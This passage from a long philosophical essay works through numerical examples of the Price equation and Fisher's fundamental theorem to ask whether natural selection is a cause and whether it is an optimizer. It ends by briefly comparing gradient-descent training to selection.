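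In the hypothetical moth population, 100 dark moths leave three young each and 900 pale moths leave two, for a mean of 2.1. If z is 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a pale one, z̄ is the share of dark moths. The covariance is 0.1 × 3 − 2.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing it by 2.1 gives a rise of 4.3 percentage points in the dark share, from 10% to 14.3%. If one in ten of the dark moths' young is pale, the second term is 0.1 × 3 × (−0.1) / 2.1, or −1.4 points, and the dark share rises only to 12.9%. Counting gives the same answer, since 270 of the 2,100 young are dark.

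To prove the equation, we write z′ for the average value among a parent's offspring. The average in the next generation is then E(w·z′) / w̄, because a parent with three offspring counts three times. Writing z′ as z + Δz and subtracting z̄ gives the equation. No step depends on what w and z measure, so the equation also holds for things that don't reproduce. For example, three pebbles might weigh 10, 20 and 30 grams, and three others 20, 30 and 40 grams. If we match the 40-gram pebble to the 20-gram one in the first set, the other two to the 30-gram one, and none to the 10-gram one, the first term is 6.67 grams and the second is 3.33. They add up to 10, the difference between the two averages. Another matching would usually change both terms, but they would still add up to 10.

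If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, and the first term gives Li's theorem, on which Matthen and Ariew relied. They are right that neither result depends on what causes growth, but for the same reason, neither can show whether selection is a cause.

Okasha and Otsuka show in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the Price equation's two terms do not necessarily measure the separate effects of selection and transmission. The table shows the moth example with one factor removed at a time. Giving every moth the average of 2.1 young removes selection.

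| Young per dark and pale moth | Dark moths' young that are pale | Change in dark share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | one in ten | +2.86 points |
| 3 and 2 | none | +4.29 points |
| 2.1 and 2.1 | one in ten | −1.00 point |
| 2.1 and 2.1 | none | 0 |

Removing selection turns a rise of 2.86 points into a fall of 1, so selection made a difference of 3.86 points, not the 4.29 in the equation's first term. By the same method, transmission made a difference of −1.43. The two differences add up to 2.43 points, not the actual rise of 2.86, because the pale young have a larger effect when dark moths have more offspring.

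The third row also assumes that changing how many young the moths have wouldn't change how many of them are pale. This causal assumption can be false. Okasha and Otsuka imagine a gene that raises fertility but also makes its bearers move to a place with high radiation, where fewer survive and more of their offspring carry mutations. Changing where these organisms go would affect both reproduction and transmission.

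In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) objects that Okasha and Otsuka's counterfactual account is poorly justified and that they set aside hidden common causes for simplicity. He prefers partial derivatives, which measure how fast a result changes as one quantity varies while the others stay fixed. In the first row, for instance, raising the dark moths' average from 3 young to 3.1 would add about 0.37 points to their share. This method doesn't require imagining a population without selection. But we still need to know whether the other quantities would stay fixed if someone really changed the first one, and the equation doesn't contain that information.

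### Plants on polluted soil

The covariance also doesn't show why organisms with a trait have more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two genotypes of an annual plant that do equally well in the same conditions. Lead in the soil harms both equally. Their seeds scatter at random over clean and polluted ground, but by chance more of one genotype's seeds land on polluted ground, so that genotype has fewer offspring.

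Suppose ten seeds of genotype M and ten of genotype N scatter over twenty places, ten polluted and ten clean, with one seed landing in each. Seven of the M seeds and three of the N seeds land on polluted soil. (Random scattering produces an imbalance at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time.) If a plant on polluted soil produces 10 seeds and a plant on clean soil produces 20, M plants average 13 seeds and N plants average 17. The covariance between being an N and the number of seeds is 1, and the average across all the plants is 15 seeds, so N's share rises by 1/15, from 50% to 56.7%.

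In a second field, the soil is the same everywhere, but one genotype grows faster and shades the other. If the fast growers average 17 seeds and the slow growers average 13, every number in the Price equation is the same as in the first field. The encyclopedia classifies the second case as natural selection and the first as a kind of drift.

A causal graph shows the difference. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly causes the second. In the second field, arrows run from genotype to growth rate and from growth rate to number of seeds. In the polluted field, the arrow to number of seeds comes from the soil, and no chain of arrows connects genotype to number of seeds. Genotype and soil are correlated only because of where the seeds happened to fall. Both graphs also have an arrow from a plant's genotype to the genotype of its seeds, so N's share can rise in the polluted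 field even though being an N doesn't affect how many seeds a plant produces.

We can tell the two cases apart by changing the genotype. If we replace a slow-growing seed with a fast-growing one in the same place, the new plant will probably leave more seeds. Replacing an M seed with an N seed in the polluted field makes no difference to how many seeds the plant leaves. Biologists do something similar in "common garden" experiments, in which they grow different genotypes in conditions as similar as possible.

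A statisticalist can also distinguish the cases by saying that M and N have the same expected number of seeds, 15, and that N's rise departs from expectation. But a census of the field gives 13 and 17. To get 15, a biologist has to know that lead harms both genotypes equally and that the seeds scattered at random, or else count seeds for many years until the chance differences average out.

Even a long record of N's advantage over M may not show what causes it. Suppose that M plants have always grown near a smelter, and that seeds fall close to their parents. N then gains on M every year, and a forecast based on the record would be accurate until someone cleaned up the soil. A common garden experiment would have shown in advance that N's advantage came from the soil.

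### Prediction and causal models

This is close to the main argument of Otsuka's *A critical review of the statisticalist debate* (2016). He accepts that the Price equation and Li's theorem are mathematical truths but denies that biologists use them to predict or explain evolution. To calculate the covariance, we need to know how many offspring each organism has. If offspring resemble their parents, we then already know what the next generation will be like, so there is nothing left to predict.

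Plant and animal breeders use the breeder's equation to predict how much the average of a trait will change, which is S × h². The selection differential S is the parents' average, counting each parent once per offspring, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability h² is, roughly, the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on. The table shows four equally common kinds of plant, whose height depends on both their genes and their soil. Seeds inherit their parent's genes and land on rich or poor soil at random.

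| Genes | Soil | Height | Seeds if only soil matters | Seeds if only height matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall | rich | 110 cm | 3 | 3 |
| tall | poor | 100 cm | 1 | 2 |
| short | rich | 100 cm | 3 | 2 |
| short | poor | 90 cm | 1 | 1 |
| **Average height, weighted by seeds** | | | 102.5 cm | 102.5 cm |
| **Average height of next generation** | | | 100 cm | 101.25 cm |

In both cases S is 2.5 cm and h² is one half, so the breeder's equation predicts that the plants will become 1.25 cm taller. This prediction is correct if height affects the number of seeds. But if soil affects both height and the number of seeds, and height itself has no effect on seeds, the plants don't become taller at all, because tall and short plants in the same soil leave the same number of seeds. Otsuka concludes that a correlation between a trait and fitness is not enough for the trait to evolve, and that the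 equation works only if certain causal assumptions are true.

In *Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics*, Otsuka (2014) derived standard predictive equations from causal models. In the model for the breeder's equation, genes affect a trait, the trait affects the number of offspring, and offspring inherit the genes. The environmental influences on these variables are independent of one another, and all the effects are linear. With one gene, the predicted change is

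Δz̄ = β·α²·Var(X) / w̄.

Here X is the gene version, α is its effect on the trait, and β is the trait's effect on the number of offspring. If X is +1 for tall genes and −1 for short ones, α is 5 cm and Var(X) is 1. When height matters, each extra centimetre adds 0.1 seeds, so β is 0.1 and the change is 0.1 × 25 × 1 / 2 = 1.25 cm. When only soil matters, β is 0, so the change is also 0.

A statisticalist could reply that the breeder just chose the wrong statistic. Counting seeds by gene instead of by height would have given the right answer in both cases. Plants with tall genes leave four of every eight seeds if only soil matters and five of every eight if height matters. This reply is correct for an unchanged field. But suppose the breeder plans to fertilize the whole field, making all the soil rich. The breeder can't predict what will happen next from the old counts, but can from the causal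 models. If only soil matters, all the plants will leave three seeds and neither gene will have an advantage. If height matters, plants with tall genes will leave three seeds and the others two.

Otsuka goes too far when he sums up his view of the identities as "No causal assumption in, no prediction out". Someone who assumes that two funds will keep growing at 6% and 2% can predict each fund's share of their combined total without knowing why they grow. Knowledge of causes helps us judge when that assumption is safe, and we usually need it when we are about to change the conditions ourselves. Otsuka also admits that his derivations show only that causal assumptions are sufficient for the equations, not necessary.

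He points out that biologists do look for causes. Malte Andersson, for example, altered the tails of male widowbirds and found that longer tails helped them attract mates. Ariew and colleagues had claimed that explanations in population genetics need only a population's statistical properties. The plant example is strong evidence against this claim, at least for explanations that use the breeder's equation.

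However, most of the arrows in Otsuka's model connect facts about one plant, such as its height and its number of seeds, and statisticalists already accept these relations as causal. Otsuka identifies selection with the causal relation between a trait and fitness, and argues that changing the strength of this relation would change how the population evolves. In *Why a Convincing Argument for Causalism Cannot Entirely Eschew Population-Level Properties*, McLoone (2018) doubts that a case for causalism can rest on individuals alone. Otsuka's formula seems to support this doubt, because it includes Var(X), a property of the population and not of any one plant. If every plant has the same genes, Var(X) is zero, and no value of β will change the average height.

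### Questions the debate ran together

Otsuka blames the length of the dispute on both sides' "overconfidence in conceptual analysis". Causalists such as Millstein distinguish two kinds of sampling process and call them "selection" and "drift", but Otsuka thinks they still have to show that these processes produce the changes that the equations describe. He says statisticalists conclude from an equation's form that it has no causal content, without asking what biologists must assume to derive it.

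This diagnosis fits some of the arguments better than others. It fits the dispute over whether an eight-year run of mostly warm weather produced selection or drift, which turned out to depend on a definition. But a derivation can't replace conceptual analysis altogether. It can show that Var(X) appears in a formula, but we need an account of causation to decide whether a variance can be a cause.

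Pence thinks the debate merged several questions, and he takes up only the one about what causes what. He starts from a diagram by Matthen and Ariew that treats Darwinian selection and selection in population models as two separate processes. He thinks the diagram leaves out the organisms and populations involved and how those two levels are related. His own diagram therefore includes what exists at each level, its properties, and the principles by which those properties change. In the plant example, the lower level contains plants with heights and seeds, and the upper level contains a field with an average height and a variance. The two levels must be related because the plants make up the field.

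Otsuka has shown that the breeder's equation, which describes the whole field, rests on causal facts about the plants in it, and Pence's diagram makes this easier to see. Whether the field's variance is also a cause, or just a summary of how the plants differ, is a separate question.

### Comparing causal decompositions

Biologists who use the Price equation to study causes usually know that the equation alone can't identify them. *The Inductive Theory of Natural Selection* (Frank 2014) divides the theory of natural selection into two parts. Deductive theory starts with a population and some rules and calculates what will happen. Inductive theory starts with a change that has happened and assigns parts of it to different causes. There is more than one way to assign them, and Frank thinks the theory's purpose is to compare these ways.

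The earlier example of altruism shows how two decompositions can fit the same facts. Altruists averaged 0.7 more offspring than selfish organisms, and one decomposition attributes this whole difference to altruism. But altruists had 0.5 fewer offspring than selfish members of the same group, and they lived in groups where the share of altruists was 36 percentage points higher on average. Each additional 10 points added a third of an offspring. The second decomposition therefore gives −0.5 for being an altruist and +1.2 for living among altruists, which also adds up to 0.7. Only the second correctly predicts what would happen if a selfish organism became an altruist or moved to the other group.

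Okasha and Otsuka give a case in which the group makes no difference to an individual's fitness. Suppose fast deer leave three young and slow deer two, whatever herd they live in. If one herd is 80% fast and an equally large herd is 20% fast, the herds average 2.8 and 2.2 young. A version of the Price equation divides the covariance between speed and fitness into a part within herds, here 0.16, and a part between them, 0.09. Moving a deer to the other herd wouldn't change how many young it leaves, so the part between herds doesn't show that over a third of the selection acts on herds.

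Frank's view sounds causalist, but he is cautious about the word "cause". He observes that we have access only to correlations. Following C. C. Li, whose theorem the statisticalists use, he treats "cause" and "effect" as statistical terms, much like "predictor" and "response". A decomposition is then a hypothesis about causes that biologists can test with further predictions. A statisticalist could accept this as an account of how biologists work. But if "cause" meant no more than "predictor", both decompositions of the altruists' advantage would be equally good, and biologists would have no reason to prefer the one that correctly predicts the results of interventions.

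### Formal causal inference in 2026

Two recent papers apply the mathematics of causal inference to evolution. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) treats each mutation as a natural experiment. When a microbe divides and one of its offspring has a mutation, that offspring is like a treated patient, and the parent, with otherwise the same genes and environment, is the untreated control. The difference between their fitnesses over the same period estimates the mutation's effect.

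For this estimate to be valid, mutations must occur independently of whether they would help, and one organism's mutation must not affect another's fitness. Under these conditions and a constant relation between type and fitness, Iacovacci proves that average fitness changes by

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E(w·τ) / w̄,

where τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a parent's offspring. If the pale young of dark moths in the first example are mutants, then τ is −0.1 for dark moths and 0 for pale ones. The first term is 0.043 and the second is −0.014, so average fitness rises from 2.1 to about 2.129.

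As Iacovacci says, this is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. He adds conditions under which its second term measures a causal effect. The result covers asexual organisms with one set of genes in an unchanging environment, and it leaves out drift. Using the parent as a control also seems safer for bacteria than for organisms whose chances of reproducing change with age.

The theorem has little bearing on the philosophical dispute. It gives a causal meaning to the effects of mutations on organisms, which statisticalists never denied. The term for selection is still a variance, and the proof doesn't show whether that variance is a cause. Calling evolution a process of causal inference also doesn't mean that anything draws an inference, since the population changes in the same way whether or not a biologist compares mutants with their parents.

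In *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a causal graph from correlations in data. Statisticians have long known that selection can distort these correlations, as when educated people are more likely to answer a survey. The usual graphs represent selection as a single filter. Dai and colleagues show that such graphs can give wrong answers about an evolved population, because its ancestors were filtered in every generation and passed on the traits that helped them get through.

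Suppose that the pumps in a bacterium's cell wall lower the amount of a drug inside it, that the drug affects how fast the cell grows, and that fast-growing cells reproduce. Pumps affect growth only through the drug. If we filtered a single generation by growth, the number of pumps would still not help predict growth among cells containing the same amount of drug. But ancestors with few pumps needed other inherited growth advantages to reproduce, and they passed on both those advantages and their low number of pumps. Among their descendants, cells with fewer pumps may therefore grow faster than others containing the same amount of drug. Someone who used the one-filter graph might wrongly conclude that pumps affect growth directly.

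Dai and colleagues prove that repeated selection can add such correlations but can't remove any that the one-filter graph implies. They also give a procedure for inferring features of the causal graph from such data, and they prove it sound and complete, meaning that its conclusions are correct and that it finds everything the correlations could establish. The proofs assume that biologists have measured all the relevant traits and that a separate heritable factor lies behind each one, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The model allows the effects of traits to change, as they did for dark moths when the air became cleaner.

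This work supports Otsuka's claim that statistics can mislead without a correct causal model. But the selection variables in its model record only whether each ancestor reproduced, and the arrows into them come from that ancestor's own traits. The model has no variable for a population's variation in fitness, so a statisticalist could use it without conceding that such variation is a cause.

### Whether evidence can decide

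If both sides can accept the same theorems and experiments, perhaps no evidence could decide between them. In *Causalism versus Propensionism in the Philosophy of Biology*, Cernea (2024) suggests something similar about a narrower dispute. Some philosophers hold that differences in traits directly cause differences in reproduction. Others, such as Brandon, think that a proper explanation must also mention organisms' propensities to reproduce. Cernea has found no biological explanation that works better on one view than on the other. He thinks that scientific practice underdetermines the choice and that only further philosophical work can settle it.

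He doesn't extend this conclusion to statisticalism, and says that underdetermination is probably not useful there because the differences seem to go much deeper. That caution seems partly justified. Scientific practice does bear on the claim that population models need no information about causes, since a breeder who ignored the soil would make a wrong prediction. But statisticalists could give up that claim and still say that all the causes are in the plants. I find it hard to think of an experiment that would refute this, because the only way to change the variance in a field is to change plants. The variance can still be a cause on Woodward's theory of causation. A statisticalist who disagrees needs a different theory, and we can't tell which theory is better by counting seeds.

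## Whether natural selection is an optimizer

Ecology textbooks often say that natural selection maximizes fitness, or that it designs animals to maximize theirs. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes three that do, and adds that most population geneticists doubt whether anyone can justify such claims. If selection maximizes something, it sounds as though it must be a cause. But people who call selection an optimizer can mean at least three things:

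1. Some quantity, such as average fitness, tends to rise.
2. The population reaches one of a small set of states from many starting points, and returns to that set after a disturbance.
3. Something acts so as to raise the quantity.

We only need to measure a quantity repeatedly, or prove a theorem about it, to show that it tends to rise. The average growth rate of the investor's two funds rose every year, even though neither fund's own growth rate rose and nobody moved money between them.

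The definition in terms of a small set of states comes from Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, which covers computer programs, living things and simple physical systems. To test a system against it, we have to start the system in different states and disturb it. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size. A satellite nudged into a new orbit doesn't return to the old one, so it fails.

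The sickle-cell gene passes this test. With the survival rates used earlier, the sickle version settles at one ninth, or about 11%, of all copies of the gene. If migration raised its share to 30%, it would fall to about 14% after ten generations and keep approaching 11%. If its share dropped to 5%, it would slowly rise back toward 11%.

The definition may be too broad, though. Flint allows the small set to contain different states, since a tree can reach its full size in many shapes. Suppose a population has 20 copies of a gene, in two equally good versions. Without mutation, drift eventually leaves it with 20 copies of one version and none of the other, whatever mix it started from and however often someone changes the mix along the way. These two end states are a small part of the 21 possible mixes, so pure drift seems to count as optimization. To exclude it, we would have to say what makes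 some states better than others, which the definition doesn't include.

The claim that something acts so as to raise a quantity needs a different kind of evidence, because a quantity can rise, and a population can return to the same state, without any goal. Flint compares the ball in the valley with a ball that a robot is trying to get to the bottom. A barrier across the slope stops the ball when it is alone, but the robot lifts it over. We can point to the robot, and what it does depends on whether the ball is getting closer to the bottom. Anyone who says that selection acts to raise average fitness has to find something that does what the robot does. Average fitness can't do this, because it is a number that biologists calculate from many births and deaths. Treating it as a goal that draws populations towards it reifies a statistic.

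### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The best-known argument that selection raises average fitness comes from Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, the theorem seems to imply that average fitness can't fall. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

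Natural selection raises a population's average fitness in some models but not in others. Sewall Wright imagined a landscape in which each place stands for a possible genetic makeup of a population and its height for the population's average fitness. In this picture, selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak. This happens in models with one gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and differences only in survival. But in 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran described a model with two genes in which average fitness falls. This can happen if, for example, two gene versions work well together in a parent but badly with the versions they meet in its offspring. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, whom Birch quotes, concludes that "hill-climbing metaphors are too crude" for Mendelian inheritance.

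Geneticists thought for decades that Fisher's theorem was true only in special cases. In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, Price (1972) argued that they had misread it, and that Fisher was describing only the part of the change in average fitness that he attributed to selection. In *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, Frank (1995) ranks this interpretation among Price's three lasting contributions, alongside his equation. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, trace the misreading partly to the contrasting views of evolution that Fisher and Wright promoted.

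On Price's reading, we first give each gene version an average effect on fitness, b. This is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if a random organism had one more copy of that version. Let Q be the version's share of the copies, and let a prime mark the values a moment later. If we scale the effects suitably, average fitness is the sum of b·Q over all the versions, and it changes by

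Σ b·(Q′ − Q) + Σ (b′ − b)·Q′.

In the first sum, the shares change and the effects stay the same. By Fisher's theorem, this sum equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. To get this variance, we add up the average effects of each organism's genes and take the variance of those totals across the population. If we count time in generations, we also divide by average fitness. The second sum covers changes in the effects, which Fisher called changes in the environment. He counted crowding and the mix of genes in the population as part of the environment, along with the climate and other species.

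The first sum can't be negative, but the second can, and it can outweigh the first. Price says selection always makes a species fitter to live "under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Since the conditions keep changing, he thinks average fitness is about as likely to fall under selection as to rise.

Fisher thought that selection constantly raises average fitness while crowding and a worsening environment bring it back down, so he didn't expect it to keep rising. He measured fitness as a rate of population growth. A species that grew by even 1% a year would be about 21,000 times as numerous after a thousand years, so the average rate has to stay near zero in any species that neither dies out nor overruns the Earth.

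### A case in which selection lowers average fitness

Organisms can worsen their own environment just by becoming more common. Suppose asexual organisms are either cooperators or defectors, and each meets one random partner in its life. Two cooperators leave three young each, and two defectors leave one each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves five. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

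If 10% of the population are defectors, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 young, and a defector can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 2.89, so defectors make up 0.1 × 4.6 / 2.89 = 15.9% of the next generation.

| | Share of defectors | Young per cooperator | Young per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 10.0% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| Second generation, if each type did as well as before | 15.9% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 3.00 |
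| Second generation, as it actually does | 15.9% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |

Fisher's theorem describes the step from the first row to the second. The variance in fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.9² = 0.325, and dividing it by the average fitness, 2.89, gives a rise of 0.112. The step from the second row to the third is due to the change in conditions. Both types now meet more defectors and do worse, which lowers the average by 0.187. Overall, average fitness falls from 2.89 to about 2.82.

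Average fitness continues to fall. It is 3 − x − x² when a share x of the population are defectors, so it falls as x grows, and x keeps growing because defectors always do better than cooperators. After eight generations, more than 99% of the population are defectors and average fitness is about 1.02, close to its minimum of 1. The example includes no drift, mutation or change in the weather, so nothing opposes selection.

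By Flint's definition, this population is an optimizing system. It ends up with only defectors from any starting point that includes some, and if someone replaced half of the defectors with cooperators, the defectors would take over again. Their share rises in every generation while average fitness falls, so calling selection an optimizer tells us very little unless we name the quantity it optimizes.

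### How much of the change is due to selection

In the first generation, average fitness fell by a total of 0.075, but it isn't obvious whether selection lowered it by that amount or raised it by 0.112. Grafen (2018) defends Fisher's answer, 0.112, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. He divides the total change into Fisher's part, a part due to mating reshuffling genes into new combinations, and a part due to changes in each genotype's fitness.

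He argues that reshuffling can't be selection, because it can change an average even when all organisms are equally fit. Suppose everyone in one generation carries a single copy of the sickle-cell gene. Nobody has an advantage, so there is nothing to select. But only half of their children will be carriers, while a quarter will have no copies and a quarter will have two. With the earlier survival rates, the average chance of surviving falls from 100% to 77.5% of a carrier's (0.25 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 20).

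He has another reason for excluding changes in how well each genotype does. They happen after selection has acted, and Darwin's point was that selection works without foresight. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors have already spread by the time the next generation meets its partners.

Birch disagrees, because selection helped bring about the new conditions. This seems right if we are asking what selection caused. Suppose someone removed enough young defectors in each generation to keep their share at 10%. The conditions would stay the same, and average fitness would stay at 2.89. The spread of the defectors was therefore a cause of the worse conditions, and their advantage caused the spread. Selection has no foresight, but a cause doesn't need foresight to have an effect.

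Grafen's figure is still meaningful. If one person at a concert stands up, she sees better, but if everyone stands up, nobody does. We can ask how standing affects one person's view while the others stay as they are, or what happens once everyone has responded to the same incentive. Fisher's theorem answers the first kind of question. This doesn't imply that selection tends to raise average fitness and something else prevents the increase, because in this example selection produces the thing that prevents it.

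Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the theorem describes the effect of selection in a constant environment, in Fisher's broad sense of "environment". Birch objects that this makes the claim empty in cases like the prisoner's dilemma, because selection can't act there without changing the mix of types, which is part of the environment.

### What the population maximizes and what its members maximize

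When biologists talk about maximization, some mean average fitness, but those who study animal behaviour usually mean that each animal acts as if it were trying to maximize its own fitness. Birch sorts maximization claims by whether they concern the population's average or individuals, and by whether they concern where a population comes to rest or the direction in which it moves. Each of the four resulting claims is true in one of two cases, the prisoner's dilemma or the sickle-cell gene, and false in the other.

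| | Prisoner's dilemma | Sickle-cell gene |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness rises as the population changes | no | yes |
| Average fitness is highest where the population comes to rest | no, it is lowest | yes |
| The population moves towards a state in which every member has the best available trait | yes | no |
| Every member has the best available trait where the population comes to rest | yes | no |

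An organism does best by defecting whatever its partner does, because it has five young instead of three if its partner cooperates and one instead of none if its partner defects. When everyone defects, no organism could do better by changing its behaviour alone, though all would do better if they all cooperated. With the sickle-cell gene, average fitness settles at the highest value possible under random mating, about 91% of a carrier's. Carriers are the fittest, yet four-fifths of the people conceived are not carriers. Selection can even reduce the proportion of carriers. If the sickle version started at 30% of all copies of the gene, carriers would fall from 42% of those conceived to 20%.

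Grafen leaves maximization aside in his 2018 paper and argues only that selection improves fitness. In earlier work, he tried to prove a connection between changes in gene frequency and the best available behaviour. He showed that, under certain assumptions, every organism does the best it can if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no feasible alternative that would spread if it appeared.

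Birch accepts the proofs but points out that we can't use these conditions to predict where a population will stop changing. The population of sickle-cell carriers meets both conditions, since everyone in it has the best genotype, but it changes in the next generation. When the sickle version makes up one ninth of all copies, its share stays the same even though people differ in fitness. Grafen's proofs also assume no mutations, which is awkward because a mutation could remove the obstacle.

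The biologist Peter Hammerstein gives mutation a central role in evolution. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop. If a mutation protected people from malaria without causing anaemia, it would spread, and eventually everyone could have the best available trait. No theorem can settle whether this will happen, because it depends on whether such a mutation occurs and whether malaria lasts long enough for it to spread.

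Birch concludes that biologists should stop looking for a universal law of maximization and ask when particular kinds of maximization occur. If an animal's behaviour is close to the best available, that is evidence about its past, such as how its ancestors mated or how long their environment stayed the same. This is a sensible use of the mathematics, because biologists then have to test whether selection has optimized each trait rather than assume it.

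Okasha reaches a similar conclusion. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. In his chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha adds that even when selection moves a population uphill, it doesn't usually take the steepest route. He thinks comparing the process to someone choosing the means to a goal is misleading.

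Okasha is more tolerant of talk about the goals of organisms. A biologist may say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, and treat the cactus as if it wanted to survive. This is useful when all the organism's traits evolved because they helped it survive and reproduce, but some traits evolve for other reasons. Plants inherit their mitochondria through seeds and usually not through pollen, so a mitochondrial gene can spread by stopping a plant from making pollen, even if the plant has fewer descendants as a result. Okasha says that male sterility can be a goal of the gene but not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could just as well say the plant tolerates it, since people with conflicting desires are agents too. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these descriptions, but both are about things that selection has produced, and neither implies that selection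 itself has a goal.

### Selection without a goal

Statisticalists argue that if natural selection is just the sum of many births and deaths, it can't have a goal. Matthen and Ariew compare it to a hidden hand, in which a pattern emerges from events that have no tendency to produce it. They reject any view that makes selection "an influence with inherent direction".

Matthen and Ariew direct this against a common way of explaining why organisms are imperfect. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for assuming that selection is powerful enough to overcome almost any constraint. Matthen and Ariew think that Gould and Lewontin, by putting the criticism in these terms, share a mistake with the biologists they criticize. Both sides assume that selection would produce the best possible organism "by itself", and disagree about how much constraints prevent it. Matthen and Ariew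 reject this assumption, as they rejected the force analogy, because selection never acts without some system of inheritance. They suggest that the biologists' real mistake was to explain traits by their advantages and leave out how organisms inherit them. By this standard, Darwin made the same mistake, because his explanations would have failed under the blending inheritance he assumed.

This is a good objection to the idea that selection would reach an optimum if nothing interfered. The prisoner's dilemma strengthens it, because average fitness falls to its minimum even though defectors breed true and no constraint on inheritance holds the population back. But the objection doesn't depend on statisticalism. A causalist can agree that selection has no goal, since most causes, such as droughts, have none.

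People in online forums sometimes go further and say that evolution isn't even a process. In their view, Darwin only noticed a selection effect. We see organisms that are good at surviving because those are the ones still around, and nothing favoured them. They challenge anyone who disagrees to say which species is winning. Chickens outnumber people, and ants far outnumber chickens. Mitochondria are in nearly every animal and plant, but they no longer live independently. Others reply that gravity turns clouds of gas into stars, and that we can call this a process, or even optimization, without supposing that gravity has a goal.

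The question about the winning species shows that evolution has no single measure of success. But selection, as biologists use the word, compares rival types within a population, such as dark and pale moths, and we can usually tell which type is spreading. The comparison with a selection effect is less convincing. If we fish in a pond with a wide-meshed net, we catch only large fish, so our catch gives a false impression of the pond, but the pond itself hasn't changed. If we keep the large fish and do this for years, the pond will end up with smaller fish. Natural selection is like the years of fishing because it changes the population itself. The share of dark moths rose in industrial Britain, and it would have risen even if nobody had counted them.

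Some of the sceptics also say that only atoms exist, and that "process" is just a word in our description of them. This argument would apply equally to squirrels, yet the same sceptics call a squirrel a cause when it looks for food. The argument is also much more radical than statisticalism, since statisticalists accept that organisms cause births and deaths.

### Optimizers and causes

Whether selection is a cause and whether it is an optimizer are partly independent questions. A statisticalist can accept that average fitness sometimes rises and that the sickle-cell gene returns to the same frequency after a disturbance, while holding that both are results of many separate matings and deaths. A causalist can say that selection, through differences in fitness between cooperators and defectors, caused average fitness to fall.

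Whether selection is a cause bears on whether it is an optimizer only through the claim that selection acts to raise fitness. That claim is false if selection isn't a cause, and may be false even if it is. The prisoner's dilemma is evidence against the claim, because defectors spread even though this lowers average fitness. Something that acted to raise average fitness, as the robot acts to move the ball, would have stopped them.

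The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Darwin's theory with making possible "a purely causal account of teleology", meaning an account of why things in nature seem to have purposes. Causalists may not need maximization to explain why organisms are so well suited to their surroundings, because selection for a trait can improve the trait without maximizing anything. Suppose a sooty wood has enough food for 1,000 adult moths a year. When all the moths are pale, each leaves one surviving offspring on average, because the population stays the same size. A dark form then appears, birds overlook it, and it takes over. The wood still feeds only 1,000 moths, so each still leaves one surviving offspring on average. The moths are now much harder to see because being hard to see helped dark moths survive while there were pale ones for the birds to eat instead.

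## Describing machine-learning training as selection

The moths in the sooty wood became harder to see without anything aiming at that result. Some writers on artificial intelligence think training shapes neural networks in much the same way. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers define a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates which direction of change in the parameters would reduce the loss fastest and moves them a small step that way. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

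*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as "a selective force" that amplifies useful patterns among a network's random starting parameters. The online essay *Optimisation* also describes gradient descent as a selective process, like the evolution of antibiotic resistance. It contrasts selective processes with predictive ones, such as a Connect Four program that works out what would follow each move. Selection can produce something that reliably reaches an outcome without intending to.

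One reader of the essay objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, rejects nothing and involves no competition. Another replied that it selects among all the small steps the network could take. But the computer finds the best direction by calculus, without trying the other steps, much as a walker can find the steepest way down from a contour map.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection can occur without a population or reproduction, as long as a system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. If a lock has 23 lettered wheels and we try one combination a second, spinning every wheel each time would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a given phrase. If each wheel stays put once it is right, even finding the letters one by one takes about ten minutes. Arthur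 thinks gradient descent fits this pattern. Each step uses a random sample of the data, so the parameters vary, and they change less as the network improves, so good states last longer. He admits that the gradient biases the variation but doesn't consider this a serious problem, since selective breeding is biased too.

The comparison with breeding is weak because a breeder chooses among the puppies that happen to be born, while gradient descent calculates which change to make. Gradient descent also works without random variation. If the loss is (s − 3)² and the step size is 0.1, a parameter s that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Arthur's first condition fails because nothing here is random, but the parameter still improves.

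### The same formula for moths and a learner

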